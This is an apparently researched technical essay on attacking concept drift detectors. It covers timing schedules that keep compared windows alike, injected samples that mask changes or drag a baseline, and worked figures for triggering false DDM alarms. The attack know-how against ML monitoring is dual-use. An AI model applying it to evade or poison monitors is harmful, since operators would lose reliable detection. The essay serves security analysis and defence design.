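A growing reference is much harder to evade. Let M(t) be the average of f from the start up to time t. If the next window of length l has the same average, adding it to the reference leaves the average unchanged, so M(t + l) = M(t). The stream's value at time t is f(t) = M(t) + t × M′(t), where M′ is the rate at which M changes. Since M′ also repeats with period l, any nonzero value would recur at ever larger t, and the term t × M′(t) would eventually push f out of range. M and f must therefore stay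 constant from a onwards, so an attacker can hide only what happens before the first comparison.

Streams that end allow a few more possibilities. With a sliding window of two emails, for example, the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 and so on give both windows in each comparison the same average, but the sequence has to stop once it reaches 1 and 0. Hinder and colleagues call such extra solutions boundary effects, which occur with sliding and growing references but not with a fixed one.

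Detectors that compare only complete blocks of samples are easier to attack, because an attacker can arrange the samples inside each block in any order, as long as every block has the same composition.

### Solving for the schedule

For a real stream of n samples, the conditions become a system of linear equations. Let vᵢ be the probability that sample i is drawn from P. Each compared pair of windows gives one equation, in which the average of v over the first window minus the average over the second equals zero. With windows of four samples, the first equation has the coefficients ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, −¼, −¼, −¼, −¼, followed by zeros. The next equation shifts these coefficients by one place.

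The algorithm of Hinder and colleagues collects these rows in a matrix, adds a row of ones to exclude the useless constant solution, and solves for a vector v whose product with every row is zero. It then subtracts the smallest entry of v from all entries and divides by the range, which puts them between 0 and 1. The equations for the windows still hold because the coefficients for each pair of windows sum to zero. Finally, the algorithm draws each sample from P or Q with the resulting probability.

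A stream of 1,000 samples with two sliding windows of 100 samples each gives 801 equations for 1,000 unknowns, which leaves 199 independent solutions, including the constant one. Many solutions are of little use to an attacker because they barely vary or switch between P and Q so quickly that the stream closely resembles a steady mixture. Hinder and colleagues therefore recommend restricting v to 0 and 1 or avoiding fast oscillations.

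### A test on artificial streams

Hinder and colleagues tested the predictions on streams of 1,000 samples with two features. Each distribution consists of two squares, and the change from P to Q rotates the arrangement by 90 degrees. They set the strength of the change to 5, compared with a default of 0.125 in their survey, so that a weak signal would not explain a failure to detect it. The current window held 100 samples, and the reference window started with 100 or 150. They chose each v by hand as 0 or 1, with as few switches as possible.

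The detector used MMD with a permutation test, which shuffled the samples between the two windows 2,500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce an MMD at least as large as the original one. The researchers recorded the smallest p-value across all window positions for each stream and repeated every setting 500 times. The table gives the 10% to 90% quantile range of these smallest p-values for three of the five stream types. A single 0.00 means that both quantiles round to zero.

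| Stream | Fixed, 100 | Fixed, 150 | Growing, 100 | Growing, 150 | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic throughout | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Random for 100 samples, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.00 |
| Random for 150 samples, then periodic | 0.00 | 0.22–0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00 |

The theory predicts which cells contain high values. For instance, drift in a periodic stream goes undetected with a fixed reference of 100 samples, which covers one full period. It is detected with a reference of 150, because one and a half periods have a different average. In each of the ten combinations where the theory predicts a miss, including those from the two types of stream left out of the table, at least 90% of runs had no p-value below 0.22, so a detector with a threshold of 5% would have raised no alarm in those runs.

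Hinder and colleagues report that their results matched the theory perfectly with one exception, which appears to be the stream that is random for 150 samples and then periodic, tested with a growing reference of 150. The theory predicts a p-value of zero, but the 90% quantile was 0.02. At a threshold of 5%, the detector would still have raised an alarm in at least nine runs out of ten, so the exception is of little practical use to an attacker. The p-value was probably higher because the windows differed less. If each period consists of 50 samples from P and 50 from Q, the growing reference differs from the current window by up to a sixth in a purely periodic stream, but only by up to an eighth when 150 balanced samples precede the periodic part.

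The experiment confirms the mathematics under very favourable conditions, since the researchers knew the exact windows, chose the source of every sample, and used data with two features. It does not show how well an attacker would do against live traffic.

### Windows that are too alike

The high p-values in the table are themselves suspicious, though Hinder and colleagues do not mention this. When nothing has changed, a single comparison produces a p-value below 0.10 about one time in ten. The smallest of many p-values must fall that low at least as often, so its 10% quantile should be 0.10 or less. For the ten hidden streams it was between 0.22 and 0.31, which means their windows resembled each other more closely than windows from an unmanipulated stream without drift would.

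The reason is that a strict schedule removes ordinary sampling variation. If an honest source sends P and Q at random in equal proportions, the number of P samples in a window of 100 has a standard deviation of 5. In a stream that repeats 50 of one and 50 of the other, every window of 100 contains exactly 50. In general, the variance of the count in a window of n samples is

n × v̄ × (1 − v̄) − Σ (vᵢ − v̄)²,

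where v̄ is the average of the probabilities vᵢ in the window. The first term is the variance for a steady mixture. The second measures how much the source changes within the window, so the missing variation reflects the hidden drift directly.

An operator could therefore watch for windows that match too closely, as well as for windows that differ. An attacker can make the match less close only by weakening the drift. If the probabilities alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 4, much closer to the value of 5 expected without an attack. A test for low variance would need about 65 separate windows, or 6,500 emails, to detect the difference with 80% power, and the operator would need to know which emails came from P.

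Such a check would also raise false alarms. A company whose newsletters go out every Monday has very regular weekly windows even without an attack. But if legitimate mail arrives in bunches, its windows vary more than random sampling would suggest, so an unusually regular stream is easier to spot. The check would therefore need a record of how much windows normally vary. Nobody appears to have tested it against hidden drift.

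### A reference of clean training data

Many monitors compare live data with a frozen sample of the training set. Hinder and colleagues do not discuss what their theorem implies for an attacker who arrives after training, but this can be inferred from the condition on a fixed reference. Let R be the training distribution. If legitimate traffic still follows R and the attacker supplies a share ε of each window, the window has the average distribution (1 − ε)R + εQ̄, where Q̄ is the average distribution of the attacker's samples in that window. This equals R only if Q̄ equals R, so the attacker's samples must match the clean data's distribution on average in every window.

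A spammer with a new kind of message can't meet that condition. Any phrase or layout that is more common in the new messages than in the training set also becomes more common in the window, whatever the timing. Diluting the new messages may still make the difference too small to detect, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

An attacker can hide drift by reordering familiar material. Suppose the training set contains 30% newsletters, 50% personal mail and 20% parcel notices. An attacker who controls the whole stream could keep the same proportions but send all the newsletters first, then the personal mail, then the notices, repeating this cycle once per window. The kind of mail would change drastically from hour to hour, but every window would match the reference. A spam filter would probably still work well, because it learned from all three kinds. The hidden change matters more if the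 timing itself does harm, for instance if a day's worth of parcel scams arrives in the one hour when nobody is on duty.

A sliding reference gives an attacker who starts after monitoring begins more freedom than a fixed one, but only after a noticeable start. If the stream has been clean for at least one window length, the reference contains no attack samples when the first ones enter the current window, so the two averages differ. Under the theorem, a repeating attack can remain hidden throughout only if it was already under way when monitoring began. Once both windows contain the full pattern, the difference disappears, so an operator who dismisses the first few alarms may get no more. With a fixed reference, the difference remains unless the operator adopts a new reference that contains a full period of the attack.

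### Ignoring cycles on purpose

An operator can also use this blindness to avoid unwanted alarms. A water company wants to know when a pipe leaks, but pressure in the network also varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer studied this problem in *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024), using simulated data from L-Town, a network modelled on part of the old town of Limassol in Cyprus. The data contain readings from 29 pressure sensors every 15 minutes for 364 days. Each simulated leak is between 7 and 19 mm in diameter, begins during the year and continues to the end.

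Vaquet and colleagues compared two adjacent windows of exactly one week. Each window contains seven daily cycles and one weekly cycle, so both cycles cancel in the comparison. A leak that starts and persists still changes the average. They also tried subtracting a typical week from the data, but choosing the right window gave better results and needed no leak-free history.

Other window lengths show why the match matters. For one of the leaks, a curve derived from the MMD between the two windows indicated changes at weekends when the windows were one day long. With windows slightly shorter than a week, the curve oscillated strongly. With two-week windows, the daily and weekly cycles still cancelled, but seasonal change affected the curve more than the leak did. Hinder and colleagues repeat this demonstration in their paper on attacks and suggest designing detectors so that the changes they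 miss are exactly the harmless ones.

One-week windows worked well in the simulation. Vaquet and colleagues found that a version of D3 with a linear model could detect even the smallest leaks about five days after they began. Monitoring the errors of a model that predicted one sensor's readings from the others' worked reasonably well only for leaks of about 15 mm or more.

Building a detector to ignore weekly cycles is reasonable if nobody exploits this, which is a safer assumption for leaks than for theft. Someone who steals water at the same hours every week would change the averages at first, but a week or two later both windows would contain the same losses, so comparing them would no longer reveal the theft.

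### Detectors that do not split the data

Some detectors avoid the weakness by analysing a block of data as a whole. Hinder and colleagues describe two in their survey, DAWIDD and KCpD. DAWIDD tests whether the data in a block are statistically independent of their arrival times. Arrival time doesn't help predict an email's content if the source is constant, but it predicts content very well if the first half of the block comes from P and the second from Q, even when the next block looks exactly the same. KCpD looks for the best-fitting division of the block into consecutive stretches of similar samples.

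In their paper on attacks, Hinder and colleagues state that detectors of this kind are not prone to window attacks, although they do not spell out the proof. The claim covers only attacks on the choice of windows, so a poor distance measure could still cause a miss. The detectors are also less protected when the number of samples is limited. If P and Q alternate with every email, a test for smooth relations between time and content has little to detect. But such a stream is close to a constant mixture, so the attacker has hidden little lasting change.

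The survey recommends block-based detectors when several changes may fall within one window, but notes that DAWIDD needs more data than detectors that make stronger assumptions. In the water study, DAWIDD also scored lower than the others because it detected the daily and weekly cycles that the one-week windows had cancelled out. A monitor set up to ignore harmless cycles will also miss some hostile ones, unless another source of information can tell them apart. Combining detectors with different windows also helps, since a drift then stays hidden only if it meets the conditions for every detector.

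### What the attacker must know and control

For the exact attack, the attacker must know the window length. Gower-Winter and colleagues observe that the vast majority of detectors let the operator choose it, so even an attacker who knows the software may have to guess. A slightly wrong guess can still work. For example, an attacker might design a schedule of 50 emails from P and 50 from Q for windows of 100. If the operator uses windows of 110, the share of P differs between the windows by at most 10/110, or about 0.09, while the critical KS gap for windows of that size is about 0.18. With windows of 150, the difference reaches a third, and the detector would almost certainly raise an alarm. Longer windows leave less room for error, and a schedule designed for windows of 10,000 tolerates a mistake of only about 2%.

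An attacker who knows nothing about the window can switch more often. If the pattern repeats every p emails and spends half of each period on P, the shares of P in two adjacent windows of length l differ by at most p/(2l). For a pattern of 20 emails and windows of 1,000, that is one percentage point. This is a major limitation for the attacker, because the new distribution never lasts for more than ten emails at a time. Knowing the window exactly therefore matters most to an attacker who wants to hide a long, slow change.

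Control over timing is a stricter requirement. A spammer who supplies 5% of a company's mail can vary only that 5%. The spammer can dominate the mail for a few minutes by sending everything in one short burst per window, but this doesn't change the average over the window. The spammer also has to synchronize with the detector's windows. A clock is enough if each window covers a fixed period, such as a week. If each window holds a fixed number of emails, its duration depends on how much legitimate mail arrives, which the spammer can't see.

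Hinder and colleagues caution that their constructions "might be numerically unstable" and leave the question to future work. The arithmetic above suggests that simple repeating patterns can still work despite moderate errors when windows are short. Some other solutions to the linear system are probably more fragile, particularly those that rely on the stream ending at a certain point, because a few extra samples would break them.

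## Can a small, steady share of injected samples mask a change or move the baseline?

A spammer who sends one in every twenty emails in a stream can't hide a drift by timing alone, but can choose what those emails contain. Suitable contents can offset a change in the legitimate mail, so that the windows the detector compares look alike before and after the change. If the detector updates its reference from the stream, the spammer can also shift the reference towards the emails planned for a later attack.

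### A limit for every detector

Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, worked out how large a change such an attacker can hide. In change point detection, an analyst has a full record of n measurements and looks for when their mean jumped. A drift detector on a live stream has only the measurements so far, so it will also miss any change that nobody can find in the full record.

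In their model, measurement i follows the distribution

(1 − εᵢ)Fᵢ + εᵢHᵢ,

where Fᵢ is the legitimate distribution, Hᵢ is the attacker's, and εᵢ is the chance that the measurement comes from the attacker. This chance never exceeds ε, which is below one half. The legitimate distribution has a standard deviation of at most σ and changes only at the change points. The attacker's distribution can be anything, and it can differ at every time step. This freedom is the new element, because earlier robust methods dealt with isolated outliers or with noise that had the same heavy tails throughout. Li and Yu name three effects of interest: the attacker can hide true changes, create spurious ones, or make it harder to tell when a change took place.

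Let κ be the size of the smallest jump in the legitimate mean and L the shortest stretch between two jumps. Li and Yu prove that no method is guaranteed to find the jumps when κ/σ is below the order of

√max(ε, log(n)/L).

For every method, some legitimate source and attack make the expected error in locating the changes at least n/8 measurements.

The term log(n)/L reflects ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the stretches between changes get longer, while ε does not shrink. With 5,000 measurements and an attacker's share of 5%, the two terms are equal when the changes are about 170 measurements apart. If the changes are closer together, sampling error is the main obstacle and the attacker adds little to it. If they are much further apart, the attacker's samples are the main obstacle, and lengthening the window no longer helps.

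### Where the square root comes from

A single injected sample moves the mean further if it lies further out, but a sample that lies too far out gives itself away. A legitimate distribution with standard deviation σ can have a share of about ε of its own values at a distance of σ/√ε from its mean. An operator who knows only σ therefore can't tell whether a few samples at that distance are hostile. Placing a share ε there moves the mean by

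ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε.

When injected samples make up 5% of the stream (ε = 5%), they lie about 4.5σ from the clean mean and shift the mean by about 0.22σ. In clean data, two windows of about 310 samples each would be enough to detect a jump of that size with 80% power.

The proof uses an example in which the injected samples hide the change completely. In an email version of it, no legitimate email has an attachment at first, and the spammer, who sends 5% of all mail, puts a 10-megabyte attachment in every message. Then 5% of legitimate emails start to carry a 10-megabyte attachment, and at the same moment the spammer starts putting one in only 5% of the spam. Exactly 5% of all emails have the attachment both before and after, so no comparison of attachment sizes can reveal the change, even with millions of emails. Yet the mean attachment size in legitimate email has risen from 0 to 0.5 megabytes,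 or 0.23 of the new standard deviation.

In this example the relation between inputs and labels has also reversed. Every email with a large attachment used to be spam, and now 95% of them are legitimate. A filter that learned to block large attachments would now block mostly legitimate mail, while the input-based detector reported no drift. Only a detector with access to correct labels would detect the change.

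The 0.22σ limit is only a rough guide, because the exact limit depends on the shape of the legitimate data. Another construction in the proof, applied to single samples, implies that an attacker can disguise a change completely if no event becomes more or less likely by more than ε/(1 − ε) among the legitimate samples. For an injected share of 5%, this is 5.3 percentage points. If the legitimate data follow a bell curve that moves without changing shape, the mean can jump by at most about 0.13σ under this condition. If the jump comes from rare extreme values moving from one side of the mean to the other, it can reach 0.47σ.

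The spammer in the example was active both before and after the change. A clean reference from the training period would contain no attachments, so it rules out this version of the attack but not the reverse. If 5% of legitimate emails had large attachments during training and legitimate senders later stop using them, a spammer who sends 5% of the mail can supply the missing attachments, and the current window will match the clean reference exactly.

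### A robust method and what it needs to know

Li and Yu also propose a detection method, ARC (short for adversarially robust change point detection), that comes close to the limit under certain conditions. At each point in the record it estimates the mean of the samples just before and just after, and reports a change where the difference is larger than at neighbouring points and exceeds a threshold. An ordinary average would let a few extreme samples decide the result, so ARC estimates each mean in a more careful way:

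1. It splits the samples at random into two halves.
2. In one half it finds the shortest interval that contains a set share of the samples, a little less than 1 − 2ε.
3. It averages those samples from the other half that fall inside the interval.

Samples far from the bulk of the data fall outside the interval and have no effect. Those inside can still shift the average, but the error stays below a constant times σ√ε if the windows are long enough. ARC can therefore detect jumps that exceed the limit by a constant factor.

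The method needs ε, the share of hostile data, to set the length of the interval, but an operator rarely knows it. Li and Yu note that estimating this share is impossible without assumptions about the attacker's distribution. Their automatic version, aARC, tries values between 0 and 25% on one stretch of the data and picks the one that fits best, assuming that legitimate data follow a bell curve. An attacker who sends few samples during that stretch and more later could cause aARC to choose too low a value.

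ARC's guarantee also depends on each sample having a certain probability of coming from the attacker, independently of the others, which spreads the attacker's samples fairly evenly. An attacker who chooses the timing can put them all next to a change. Li and Yu point out that this would shift the change's apparent location by as much as εn samples, or 250 in a record of 5,000 with a 5% share.

### Tests of the hiding attack

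Li and Yu simulated hidden changes using 5,000 samples drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the simplest version, the curve's mean jumped from 0 to κ halfway through. The attacker, who supplied a share ε of the samples, always sent the value κ/(2ε) before the jump and κ − κ/(2ε) after it, which kept the overall mean at κ/2. With κ = 0.6 and a share of 10%, the attacker sent 3 before the jump and −2.4 after it.

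The table shows the number of runs, out of 100, in which each method reported exactly one change. PELT is a standard method without protection against outliers. BIWEIGHT, used here with its stricter setting, limits the influence of samples more than three standard deviations from the center. R_CUSUM applies a robust test repeatedly. R_USTAT compares samples in pairs and uses only which one is larger, not by how much.

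| Attacker's share | Jump | PELT | BIWEIGHT | R_CUSUM | R_USTAT | ARC | aARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 82 | 100 | 78 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 91 | 36 | 32 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0 | 100 | 92 | 84 | 93 | 52 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 87 | 93 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 68 | 47 | 41 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 84 | 97 | 94 |

The attack defeats PELT almost completely, even when the legitimate mean jumps by 1.6 standard deviations. BIWEIGHT goes from 0 correct runs to 100 when the jump grows from 0.6 to 0.66, probably because a larger jump forces the attacker to place samples further out. At 0.6, the injected samples lie exactly three standard deviations from the legitimate mean, at BIWEIGHT's limit, and at 0.66 they lie beyond it. The same thing happens between 1.2 and 1.6 when 20% of the samples are injected. An attacker who knew the method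 could have stayed just inside the limit, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how BIWEIGHT would perform against an attack designed for it.

ARC was never the best method in the contaminated rows. Its threshold was 0.8 with a share of 10% and 1.6 with a share of 20%, which was above several of the jumps it had to find and helps explain the misses. It did better in a harder version with three jumps of 1.2 and a share of 20%. ARC and aARC each reported the right number of changes in 29 runs, compared with 23 for R_USTAT, 15 for R_CUSUM and none for the other two. Li and Yu conclude that ARC performs reasonably across all settings. That is fair, but the simulations don't show that an operator should always prefer ARC, and they also gave it the true values of σ and ε.

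All of these jumps were too large to hide completely. In normally distributed data, an attacker who injects 10% of the samples can completely hide a jump of up to about 0.28 standard deviations, and one who injects 20% can hide a jump of up to about 0.64. The simulated attacker matched only the means, and the robust methods detected the change from other features of the data.

An attacker doesn't need to know when the legitimate source will change. In another simulation, with 3,000 samples and three jumps of 1.2, the attacker supplied 20% of the samples from a bell curve whose centre rose and fell regularly. PELT found none of the jumps in any run, while R_CUSUM reported 3.02 changes on average and ARC reported 2.90.

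Li and Yu tested BIWEIGHT, R_CUSUM and aARC on real data, the daily averages of fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) in Beijing from April 2017 to February 2021. All three found the same two changes in the original data. Li and Yu then set 100 randomly chosen days from the first 1,000 to three times the data's typical deviation, and 50 of the remaining days to half the typical deviation, altering about a tenth of the record. On the altered data, BIWEIGHT and R_CUSUM missed both original changes and reported a false one in January 2020. Because aARC splits its samples at random, Li and Yu ran it 1,000 times on the altered data. It reported only the original two changes in 753 runs, and those two plus the false one in 126.

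For timing, the Beijing attacker only needed to know which days came before and after a certain date. But the attacker also had to overwrite existing measurements, which is harder than adding emails to a stream.

### How boundary samples drag a baseline

Li and Yu's limit applies to what an attacker can hide at one moment. An attacker has more time against a detector that learns from the stream. Kloft and Laskov (2012) studied a simple detector of this type in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Security researchers have used it to find attacks in web traffic. Unlike a two-window detector, it judges samples one at a time, but its baseline moves with the data in much the same way.

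The detector stores the average of n clean samples, called the centre, and a fixed radius r. It accepts a new sample if the distance to the centre is at most r, and only accepted samples update the centre. The attacker wants the detector to accept a hostile sample A that lies outside the radius. The best single step is to send a sample on the straight line from the centre to A, just inside the boundary. The detector accepts it, and the centre and boundary move slightly towards A, so the next sample can lie a little closer to A. The attacker repeats this until A falls inside the boundary.

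The speed depends on what happens to old data. If the detector keeps everything, the first injected sample moves the centre by about r/n, but later ones count for less because the average already includes more samples. After i injected samples the centre has moved by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

radii. To move it by D radii, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) samples. With n = 1,000, that is about 1,700 samples for one radius and about 147,000 for five. Nelson and Joseph had already shown this exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give a new proof.

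A detector that keeps every sample hardly adapts to legitimate changes, so operators usually want old samples to drop out. Suppose each new sample replaces an average old one, so that n stays fixed. Every injected sample then moves the centre by the full r/n, and i of them move it by i/n radii. Moving it five radii now takes only 5,000 samples instead of 147,000.

Other replacement rules don't solve the problem. Removing a random sample gives the same result on average. Removing the oldest sample, as a sliding window does, makes the attack faster at first, because the oldest samples are clean ones that lie behind the moving centre, and removing them also pushes the centre forwards. After n injected samples, the centre has moved by about 1.7 radii instead of 1.

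Kloft and Laskov expected better security from a rule that removes the old sample most similar to the new one, since this preserves the variety of the stored data. They tested it on artificial data with n = 100 and between 2 and 100 features. The centre still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when there were more features. With many features, the rule was less secure than replacing an average sample.

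### What a cap on the attacker's share achieves

These results assume that the attacker sends every sample. If legitimate traffic continues, it pulls the centre back, and the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. Suppose each sample comes from the attacker with probability ε and the legitimate samples still average to the original centre. When the centre is D radii away, an injected sample pushes it out by 1/n of a radius and a legitimate one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when

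ε = (1 − ε)D, or D = ε/(1 − ε).

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. The ceiling is 0.053 radii for a share of 5%, 0.25 for 20% and a full radius for 50%. Storing more samples (a larger n) slows the attack but does not change the ceiling, and the centre still comes within 5% of it after roughly 3n samples have arrived. In a simulation with n = 100,000, a share of 5% and 500,000 arriving samples, the centre closely followed the predicted curve.

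The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every legitimate sample. Once the centre has moved, some legitimate samples on the far side may fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second rule: if the detector rejects more than a share α of legitimate samples, it returns to a safe earlier state. The ceiling then becomes

(ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α)).

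For ε = 5% and α = 0.5% this is 0.058, barely more than before. If the operator tolerates a rejection rate of 10%, the value rises to 0.17. The proof also assumes that legitimate data are symmetric along the direction of the attack, which real data may not be.

### A test on web traffic

Whether these ceilings are low enough depends on how far hostile samples lie outside the boundary. In the preprint of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) measured this distance using 2,950 web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks from 20 classes, generated with the security-testing toolkit Metasploit. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and set the radius so that the detector would reject 0.1% of legitimate requests.

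The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. By the formula, an attacker would need to send between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. The researchers tested the 15.2% prediction, which was for the most distant attack, by simulating the poisoning with different shares of the traffic. The poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

An attacker with full control of the traffic could easily carry out the attack, even against the rule that removes the most similar sample. With 250 stored requests, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of that number. The centre moved at about half the speed expected from replacing average samples. The researchers attribute this to the approximations needed to turn the ideal attack samples into valid byte sequences.

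A share of 5.5% to 15.2% is very little traffic on a quiet website. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating that share on a highly visible site would cost more than most attackers could hope to earn, but they don't regard a limit on traffic as sufficient protection. The percentages are specific to this detector and to old traffic from one place. The share needed also grows with the attack's distance outside the boundary, from almost none just outside it to half of the traffic at a full radius.

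### Gradual poisoning of a two-window detector

With a sliding reference, the attacker only has to keep adjacent windows similar, because there is no boundary that a sample must fall inside. Suppose both windows hold 1,000 emails and the spammer's emails are all longer than any legitimate one. If the spammer's share starts at zero and rises by two percentage points per window, it reaches 20% after ten windows. The expected KS gap between adjacent windows never exceeds 0.02, far below the critical gap of 0.061. Against a fixed clean reference, the gap would have grown to 0.20.

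A spammer limited to 5% of the mail can still make a sudden change in legitimate mail look gradual. For example, if 60% of legitimate emails are short and the spammer sends only short ones, 62% of all emails are short. When the legitimate figure jumps to 65%, the spammer switches to sending only long emails, which keeps the total almost unchanged at 61.75%. Over the next ten windows, the spammer gradually returns to short emails, and the total rises by half a point per window until it reaches 66.75%.

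With windows of 10,000 emails, where the critical gap is 0.019, a detector would normally find a sudden jump of this size. The spammer's emails break the jump into steps too small to detect as they enter the sliding reference. To do this, the spammer has to know when the change will come or react to it quickly. A detector with a fixed reference would still find the change eventually, unless the spammer kept sending long emails indefinitely.

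### What enters the reference after an alarm

The response to an alarm can let hostile samples into the detector's reference all at once. When a detector finds a change, it usually discards older data, as ADWIN does, and builds a new reference from recent data. This is sensible if the legitimate source has changed, but if an attack caused the alarm, the recent data are the most contaminated in the stream.

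Suppose a detector compares the lengths of emails in blocks of 200 with those in a clean reference of 1,000, and raises an alarm when the gap between the two distributions exceeds 0.105. If a spammer's emails are all longer than any legitimate one, the expected gap equals the spammer's share of the mail. A 10% share puts the expected gap just below the threshold, so random variation will often push a block over it, and the spammer has to stay well below 10% to avoid alarms. But the spammer may want an alarm, and can cause one by filling 30% of a block, which the system then adopts as its new reference. A steady 30% share now looks normal, and because the threshold for two sets of 200 is 0.136, the expected gap stays below it for any share between about 16% and 44%. If the spammer stops, the return to clean mail will look like drift.

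An attacker's samples can enter the baseline after an alarm the attacker didn't cause. If a company redesigns its newsletters and the detector correctly reports the change, the new reference will include whatever the spammer is sending that week. The operator can trace the alarm to the newsletters and has no obvious reason to look further.

In the reset that Kloft and Laskov propose, the detector returns to a stored safe state instead of adopting recent data, so an alarm erases all of the attacker's progress. In their preprint, the detector also stops learning for a time. They suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

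Such a reset is safe only while the stored state still describes legitimate traffic. The bounds assume that the legitimate average never moves, but a drift detector has to check whether it does. After a genuine change, a detector restored to the stored state would reject legitimate samples, exceed the limit on false alarms and reset again, so it would never adapt. To count false alarms, the operator also has to know which of the rejected samples were legitimate. Kloft and Laskov measured false alarms on 500 requests they knew were harmless, but an operator with a live stream would need someone to check a fresh sample by hand.

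## How can an attacker set off a false alarm, and what does it cost?

To create false drift, an attacker injects samples that make the detector report a change when the legitimate source has not changed. A spammer has a reason to do this if the detector adopts recent data after an alarm, and the damage to the operator gives other reasons. Most attacks on drift detectors, including those of Hinder and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, try to avoid an alarm instead.

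### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm can lead the operator to waste computing time and labels and discard a good model. Repeated false alarms can also make the operator less attentive. Researchers have measured some of these effects, though rarely with an attacker present.

The cost of needless retraining is harder to measure than its frequency. *When to Retrain* (2026) notes that research on drift detectors reports delays and false-alarm rates but generally does not model the cost of retraining, a limited budget or the time it takes to deploy a new model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) counts how often a system retrained before the first change that the researchers had inserted into a stream. This count is an upper bound on false retraining because the streams also drifted naturally before that change. On all five streams, a policy that could retrain, alert a person or return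 to an older model retrained less often in that period than a simpler policy. Its overall utility was at least as good on only one stream, so avoiding needless retraining did not reliably improve overall utility.

Other estimates rest on assumptions. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) scores a false alarm as the improvement in F1 from retraining minus a constant, which the researchers set to 0.1. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* argues that adapting to a very brief change can lower accuracy more than ignoring it, because the model has to adapt to the new concept and then back to the old one. A short burst of injected samples would have this effect, but the paper compares formulas for average accuracy and doesn't measure an attack.

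Automated retraining leaves operators little time to notice a false alarm. *Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* describes a test in which the researchers fed disguised web addresses to a phishing detector. The monitor raised an alarm within 18 seconds, when the population stability index reached 0.28 against a threshold of 0.2. The system then took 27 seconds to retrain on recent data, including the new addresses, validate the model and deploy it. The test simulated a real phishing campaign, so retraining was the right response. But a faked change would start the same process, and only the validation step could prevent a model trained on the injected samples from going live.

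The labelling work a false alarm causes is easier to estimate. In *STUDD* (2021), a study of drift detection without labels, every alarm triggers a request for a batch of labels, and the researchers measure the labelling burden as the share of the stream that needs labels. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), a paper on malware classification, cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At that rate, a false alarm that requests 400 labels would take up five days of labelling. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that this makes false drift particularly dangerous where labels are scarce, but they did not measure how many labels an attack wastes.

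False drift can corrupt what a system learns. In a physical experiment in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, the attacker plays sound from a speaker to disturb an acceleration sensor while the device is still learning. This pushes the drift rate above the threshold of 2.0, so the device trains a second model on the disturbed readings. When the sound stops, the device has one model of the real normal state and one of the false state. The attacker doesn't need access to the data stream but must be close enough for the sound to reach the sensor.

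The evidence that people stop responding to alarms is mostly qualitative. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) mentioned false alerts more often than any other monitoring problem, and some teams silenced their alerts. One engineer said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day gave up on them and went back to inspecting data by intuition. They also couldn't tell whether a day with few alerts was calm or the thresholds were wrong. Neither study involved an attacker. Singh counted false alarms but not people's responses to them. An attacker could plausibly wear operators down before the real attack, but nobody appears to have tested this.

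### Pushing DDM over its threshold

An attacker needs few samples to set off an alarm in a detector that monitors a model's errors. One such detector, DDM, issues a warning when the error rate p plus its standard deviation s reaches p_min + 2·s_min, and declares drift at p_min + 3·s_min. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) gives the standard deviation after i samples as s = √(p(1 − p)/i).

Suppose a spam filter has made 50 errors in 1,000 emails and p + s is at its lowest value so far, so p_min and s_min are the current values of p and s.

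1. The error rate is 0.05 and the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.0069.
2. The warning threshold is therefore 0.0638 and the drift threshold is 0.0707.
3. The attacker now sends only emails that count as errors. After k of them, p = (50 + k)/(1,000 + k).
4. The sum p + s is 0.0629 after six errors and 0.0639 after seven, so the seventh causes a warning.
5. It is 0.0698 after 13 errors and 0.0708 after 14, so the fourteenth causes a drift alarm.

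An email counts as an error if its label differs from the filter's prediction. If the labels come from users' reports, the attacker can use several accounts to report ordinary newsletters as spam. The attacker can also cause errors with correctly labelled emails if they know how to write ones that the filter misclassifies.

The 14 errors don't have to arrive together. If the attacker supplies 10% of the emails and the filter still gets 5% of the rest wrong, the expected error rate crosses the drift threshold after about 167 emails, 17 of them from the attacker. If the attacker supplies only 5%, it takes about 426 emails, 21 of them from the attacker. DDM averages over its whole history, so spreading the errors out hardly reduces their effect.

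Timing has a larger effect on what the system learns, because the replacement model trains on the emails that arrive after the warning. If the attacker's emails arrive in an unbroken run, every email between the warning and the alarm is the attacker's. If the attacker sends only 10% of the emails, that period lasts about 90 emails, and only about nine are the attacker's.

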